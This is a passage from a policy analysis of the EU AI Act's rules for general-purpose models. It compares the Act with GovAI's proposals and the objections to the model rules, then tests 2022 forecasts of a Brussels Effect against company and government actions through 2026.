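The law presumes that a model belongs in the stricter tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. Negotiators had considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, a 100,000-fold range.

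A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold as technology improves. The Commission can also consider test results and how many people use a model. Having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU creates a separate presumption.

The definitions behind the stricter tier are less clear. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread widely and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. But most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4, such as bias and disinformation, had already appeared in smaller models, so it is uncertain which risks count as specific to the most advanced ones.

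### The deal compared with GovAI's proposals

| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | The deal, December 2023 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cover models that could endanger public safety, perhaps those above 10²⁶ operations | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, with other criteria | Close, but with a lower threshold and a wider range of harms |
| Standards from experts and other interested groups, with frequent updates | Codes of practice until formal European standards are ready | Close |
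| Reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection | Documentation and incident reports | Partial |
| A supervisory authority with power to punish | An AI Office inside the Commission | Close |
| Licences for release and possibly development, if the risks justify them | No licences | None |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities and controllability | Model evaluation and assessment of systemic risks | Close |
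| Scrutiny by outside experts | Independent scientists advise the AI Office, but developers have no general duty to hire outside assessors | Partial |
| Release rules that depend on assessed risk | A duty to reduce systemic risks, without a fixed rule for release | Partial |
| Monitoring after release | Monitoring, incident reports and corrective measures | Close |
| Strong security against theft | Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Close |

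Much of this resemblance has other explanations. Parliament had already voted for risk reduction, independent experts and an AI Office before GovAI's paper came out. Anderljung and colleagues cited Parliament's plan for the AI Office. The two tiers follow the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which puts extra duties on very large online platforms. That law may also explain why the deal considers harm to society and the number of users, two factors that GovAI had recommended in 2020.

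The computing threshold is the provision GovAI is most likely to have influenced. It entered the negotiations late, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits GovAI with the idea of regulating models by computing power. But the footnote for this cites a paper on trends in computing, which is weak evidence of who proposed a regulation. The analysis also quotes the passage about 10²⁶ operations and treats the deal as adopting that approach. A group called RCG referred readers to the same paper's appendix when it asked negotiators for computing thresholds in its *Position Paper*. GovAI's work had therefore reached people lobbying on the Act, but this doesn't show that the negotiators got the idea from GovAI.

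A web search found no briefing, letter or press comment from GovAI aimed at the trilogues, though one search can't rule them out. Other organisations did address the negotiators. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which had funded GovAI during its Oxford years, published recommendations on foundation models in July. In October, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) supported Parliament's plan for a central AI Office.

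### Objections to the model rules

Technology companies wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Industry associations complained of unclear and conflicting definitions in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a joint statement from late November, and argued that the proposed rules departed from technology neutrality and the risk-based approach. The same model can summarise a novel or rank job applicants, and only the second use threatens anyone's livelihood. If lawmakers regulate the recruitment software, they may not need to regulate the model's developer as well.

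This argument works best when the company using the model is easy to identify and willing to obey the law, and less well when someone is using a model to plan a cyberattack. Anderljung and colleagues also thought that dealing with problems in the model itself could help smaller companies build on it with confidence. They acknowledged that regulation could slow innovation and that licences could give more power to the companies that held them. The deal requires no licences, so it avoids that concentration of power, and its tiers limit the effect on innovation by keeping the heaviest duties for a few developers.

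The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, and allied researchers had the opposite concern and wanted the Act to cover all general-purpose AI. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a letter to Parliament's negotiators, likewise cited a brief on regulating foundation models that had more than 60 co-signers. A computing threshold can miss harmful models, since a smaller model trained on more or better data can outperform a larger one. GovAI's paper had made a partial concession to this view. It described its basic safety standards as suitable for other foundation models too, and called for urgent action on the risks of existing AI. But it also suggested exempting models below a computing threshold from frontier rules, to protect small and academic developers. The deal gave every general-purpose model some duties, but mostly on documentation and copyright, so it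 only partly met the demand for broad coverage.

Open-source advocates feared that strict rules would leave a few large companies in control of AI. Anyone can download, study and change an openly released model. Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face and others defended open release in a joint paper on the AI Act. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which released its image generator openly, objected to "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world".

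*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) was the fullest GovAI reply. About half of its more than 20 authors were affiliated with GovAI, and others came from research organisations including the University of Cambridge and the Legal Priorities Project. It made recommendations to developers, standards bodies and governments in general, not to the EU in particular.

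Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had usually done more good than harm, and they didn't claim that existing models were too dangerous to release. They worried that a developer can't take an open model back, and that users can remove its safeguards or train it to do new and dangerous things. Stability AI's image generator came with a safety filter that was easy to disable, so for later versions the company removed inappropriate images from the training data instead. Seger and colleagues recommended that developers assess the risks thoroughly before openly releasing any highly capable model. If the risks were too great, the developer could release the model in stages or give selected researchers access. They wanted governments to enforce such precautions when the stakes were high enough.

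Seger and colleagues argued that open release does less to spread power than its supporters expect. It lets more people adapt a model, but few can afford to build one at the frontier. Training a new foundation model cost $10–100 million in computing, and they cited a projection of $1–10 billion in the coming years. The original developer can also absorb other people's improvements and hire from the community that made them. Open release also gives the wider public little say over how companies behave, and they preferred regulation or citizens' assemblies for that purpose. These are good reasons to doubt that open release is enough to spread power, but restricting it might still concentrate power further. Seger and colleagues warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors.

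The deal exempted open models from most of the basic duties, but not from those on copyright and training content, and open models with systemic risk got no exemption. This was close to Seger and colleagues' position, although the deal didn't require developers to consider safer alternatives before releasing a model. It also left a gap that Anderljung and colleagues had identified, since a developer could openly release a model trained just below the threshold and someone else could then train it past that point. They had suggested minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with as little as a hundredth of the threshold compute, but the deal had no such rule.

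## Whether the forecast held, 2022 to 2026

Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, had published a competing forecast two months before GovAI's. He expected the AI Act to change some products worldwide but doubted that Europe alone would set the world's rules. His conclusions varied by type of system.

Engler expected a clear effect on products that EU safety law already covered, such as medical devices, vehicles and industrial machinery. Factories make these on production lines, so a second version needs a second line and more testing. Manufacturers that adapted to the Act would then want similar rules at home. But he also expected foreigners to help write the rules, because exporters of American medical devices and Japanese robotic arms follow EU rulemaking closely, and the European bodies that write technical standards work with international standards bodies.

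For software that makes decisions about people, Engler thought the effect depended on how companies build it. LinkedIn's algorithms for finding job candidates learn from one worldwide network of users, so Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, would struggle to separate out a European version. A firm that builds a new hiring model for each client would not have this problem. It might keep logs everywhere, since a logging tool costs little to reuse, but it would probably skip human oversight, which is expensive, where no law required it. Software for managing employees was an intermediate case. The vendor might comply everywhere to suit multinational clients, or charge more in the EU.

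Engler also expected most websites to tell all their visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, because the notice is trivial to add. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that it is also trivial to limit to Europe. Phone apps might show the notice only in Europe, since they often come in national versions already. Engler thought the chatbot notice would be one of the Act's more visible effects abroad, but a minor one.

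### The debate with Anderljung

Engler and Anderljung debated the question online on 9 November 2022, in an event hosted by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. The transcript, *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*, shows that they disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Anderljung wondered aloud whether they agreed on everything except how to summarise it.

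Anderljung and Engler's disagreement over medical devices was mostly about what counts as a Brussels Effect. Anderljung used the term for any effect of EU regulation outside the EU, and thought the EU's requirements would probably spread worldwide. Engler used it to mean that the EU sets the rules alone. He agreed that manufacturers wouldn't want to make two versions of a device, but noted that the US is the largest maker of medical technology and that the EU is its biggest export market. American firms had partly met earlier EU standards and partly shaped them, and if they did so again, the EU would hardly be setting the rules alone.

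Engler and Anderljung disagreed more substantially about hiring software. Engler said that vendors often build a separate model for each job posting, using local data, so making a different version for Europe costs them little. Anderljung saw more potential in systems for managing workers, and gave Uber as an example. EU rules could change how Uber assigns rides everywhere if it uses one algorithm in many markets, but probably won't if each market has its own. Engler agreed, and said it wasn't clear whether Uber used a shared algorithm or separate ones.

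Anderljung and Engler disagreed most about foundation models. Anderljung thought the Council's draft was moving in the right direction. He argued that many products may come to depend on the same few models, so poor cybersecurity in one could harm the whole market. Engler called the draft "deeply confused". He said it didn't define these models properly and abandoned the risk-based approach by treating their mere existence as dangerous. He wanted the company that puts a model to a high-risk use to bear most of the responsibility, provided the developer gives it the necessary information. Anderljung conceded that "general purpose" was probably the wrong target and that a model's place in the supply chain mattered more. The final Act regulates the models themselves, which is closer to Anderljung's position.

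Both advised the EU against rushing to be first. Anderljung pointed out that no other government was about to pass anything comparable.

### Two later criticisms

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, agreed that the effect would be limited. The Act follows product safety law, including the definition of risk by likelihood and severity that GovAI had recommended in 2020. They argued that this definition is a poor fit for fundamental rights, because some violations can't be measured and others build up from many small harms. They worried that governments copying the Act would copy this weakness too, and that companies might assume a certified product respects people's rights.

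In this way, the Act could reduce the global reach of EU policy by spreading its text without the values behind it. It could also make the problem harder to fix. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, was drafting an AI treaty based on principles such as equality and human dignity. In November 2022 the EU authorised the Commission to negotiate on its behalf and seek a treaty consistent with the AI Act. Almada and Radu feared that the treaty would then have the same gaps. They admitted that other countries can add protections the EU left out, so this side effect is more likely to come through companies than through foreign laws.

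In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Ben Crum of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam doubted that the EU would set the world's rules for AI. He preferred the theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same uncertain problem watch each other's attempts and copy what seems to work. Their laws may converge over time without anyone being in charge. Customers can replace one AI model with another more easily than they can leave a social network, so Crum expected AI to be less concentrated than the platforms that had spread earlier EU rules. He also thought the Act would be hard to copy, since much of it sets out procedures and leaves the standards for later.

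Crum thought companies could easily vary the AI in cars and medical devices between markets, whereas Engler and Anderljung expected companies to sell one version of such products. Both could be right, since the hardware comes off a production line but the maker can often change the software later, as Tesla did with Autopilot. Crum made his prediction in 2025, when he considered it too early to measure the Act's effects. His theory is hard to refute because selective copying is compatible with almost any pattern of laws.

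### What has taken effect

The Act became law in 2024, but its rules apply in stages. According to the European Parliament's research service, the first bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Transparency duties for new systems followed on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand information from developers and access to their models, but it hadn't taken action against any company by late August, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

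The high-risk rules were also due to apply from August 2026. But an amending law came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). It postponed the rules until 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses on the EU's list, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025 for the standards that companies would use to comply. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

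Before the delay became law, Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) warned that it would damage the EU's credibility and that other governments might go ahead with different approaches, which would reduce the EU's advantage from moving first. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considered the high-risk rules excessive and complained that the EU had postponed them without fixing them.

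As a result, nobody can yet test the 2022 forecasts for medical devices, worker management or biometric systems, or for requirements such as documentation and risk management. Engler's distinction between LinkedIn and local hiring tools can't be tested yet either. Some companies may be preparing early, as the European Commission encourages them to do through its voluntary AI Pact. But once the rules apply, they could still decide to follow them only in Europe.

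### What companies have done

The clearest case of a de facto effect is Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 put a hidden statistical pattern in their text and signed metadata in the media files they generate. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Anthropic does this "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide" and says it designed the marks to meet Article 50.

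Anthropic's marking of Claude's output covers the chat apps, enterprise products and the developer API, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* notes that customers can't turn it off. Older models aren't covered yet, according to United Nations University.

Anthropic has therefore changed its product outside the EU and named EU law as the reason. This also fits one of the mechanisms that Siegmann and Anderljung proposed, in which the developer of a foundation model makes products built on it meet some EU requirements by default. But Anthropic may have acted partly out of legal caution, because it can't know whether an American customer's text will end up in the EU, where the Act would apply. The practical effect is also small so far, because readers can't see the marks and Anthropic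 mostly limits its text detector to organisations that EU law makes eligible, such as regulators and fact-checkers, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

The evidence on other companies is weaker. Axios reported that Google and Meta had promised to adopt transparency and watermarking tools, and that OpenAI was publishing summaries of its training data to comply with the Act. None of this shows that the Act led them to change their products outside Europe. A data protection officer at a consulting firm told Axios that the Act's transparency notices had already spread, but she also said that watermarks can help companies defend themselves in court, which companies may want whatever the EU requires.

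*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code describes how developers can meet duties they already have in the EU, so following it isn't in itself a Brussels Effect. It could still benefit people elsewhere, because when a developer sells the same model worldwide, making it safer for Europeans makes it safer for everyone. It is hard to know how much of this work the companies would have done anyway. OpenAI published an assessment of GPT-4's risks in March 2023, before the Act had any rules for such models.

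Hajdari also reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those, about 200 companies, cited the Act in their governance disclosures. Of the companies that cited it, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU. That is fewer than 100 companies, or roughly 3% of the sample.

Those companies may be legally obliged to follow the Act, although Hajdari writes that they are not. Foreign firms that sell AI in the EU must comply wherever they have their headquarters, and American firms are the EU's leading AI suppliers, according to Nagrath (2026) in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*. Mentioning a law in a disclosure is also much easier than changing a product. Only 12.4% of companies in the study required a human to review individual AI decisions, which is one of the more expensive forms of oversight.

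OpenAI's chief executive suggested in May 2023 that the Act might lead the company to leave the EU, but he dropped the threat within the week, according to Almada and Radu. FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere*, which is critical of the Act, cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK reported delayed launches, and a third said they had removed features to comply. Removing the features everywhere would be a Brussels Effect, but removing them only in Europe would be differentiation.

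Some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by changing only their European services, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times. Its writer thought the AI Act might spread further, partly because its fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. But large fines mainly give companies a reason to comply in the EU, and they don't make it cheaper to offer the same product in Brazil.

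### What governments have done

Few governments have copied the Act, according to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, which names Canada and Brazil as the major economies moving closest to the EU's risk-based model. Canada's bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. The evidence of borrowing is strongest for Brazil's earlier bill, which drew on the EU's efforts. Almada and Radu note that a later Brazilian bill added individual rights that the AI Act lacks. This selective borrowing fits Crum's theory better than the idea that the EU sets the world's rules.

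South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI and requires labels on some generated content. It looks a lot like the EU's law, but any government worried about AI in hospitals or hiring might write a similar one on its own. Almada and Radu cite China's rules for recommendation algorithms as going further than the AI Act, so those rules are weak evidence of borrowing from it.

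Hajdari reports that the US still had no overarching federal AI law in July 2026. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected any EU-style federal law to come by way of the states. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all regulate developers of frontier models, but that alone doesn't show that they borrowed from the EU. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and GovAI's paper on frontier regulation had already used that figure, so California could have taken it from either one. A legislator's account or copied wording would be better evidence of EU influence on any of these laws.

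EU rules could also spread through treaties. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* counts national laws that implement such treaties as an indirect de jure effect. Almada and Radu don't count the EU's influence on treaty negotiations as a Brussels Effect, because the EU isn't acting alone. In a separate draft chapter, *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, Almada expected the Act to be influential, but perhaps less than the GDPR, because the Act relies on EU institutions and on compromises specific to EU politics.

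### The forecasts against the record

In the table, a forecast counts as having held if at least one well-documented case fits it. This is a lenient test, but a much stricter one isn't possible for forecasts such as "likely for some".

| Forecast from 2022 | Evidence to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| De facto effect likely for regulated products and plausible for worker management | The EU has postponed these rules to August 2028 and December 2027 | Untested |
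| Documentation and risk management likely to spread more easily than some other high-risk requirements | The same postponement | Untested |
| Little de facto effect for government uses, education and credit scoring | The same postponement | Untested |
| Some companies extend disclosure rules beyond the EU | Anthropic marks output from new Claude models worldwide and cites Article 50 | Borne out by one clear case |
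| De facto effect likely for some foundation models | Anthropic's marks also reach products built on Claude; the code of practice has no proven effect abroad | Borne out, but only for marking |
| Large US technology companies stay in the EU | OpenAI withdrew its threat to leave, and US firms remain the leading suppliers | Borne out so far |
| Other governments adopt rules influenced by the EU | Brazil's early bill drew on the EU's efforts, but already existed when GovAI made the forecast; later borrowing is unproven | Untested |
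| Federal adoption of EU-style law in the US is unlikely | No overarching federal law as of July 2026 | Borne out so far |
| China is more likely than the US to borrow from the EU | Similar rules, but no proof of borrowing by either | Untested |
| EU rules spread more than American or Chinese ones | Isolated cases of EU influence, with no comparable measure for the US or China | Untested |
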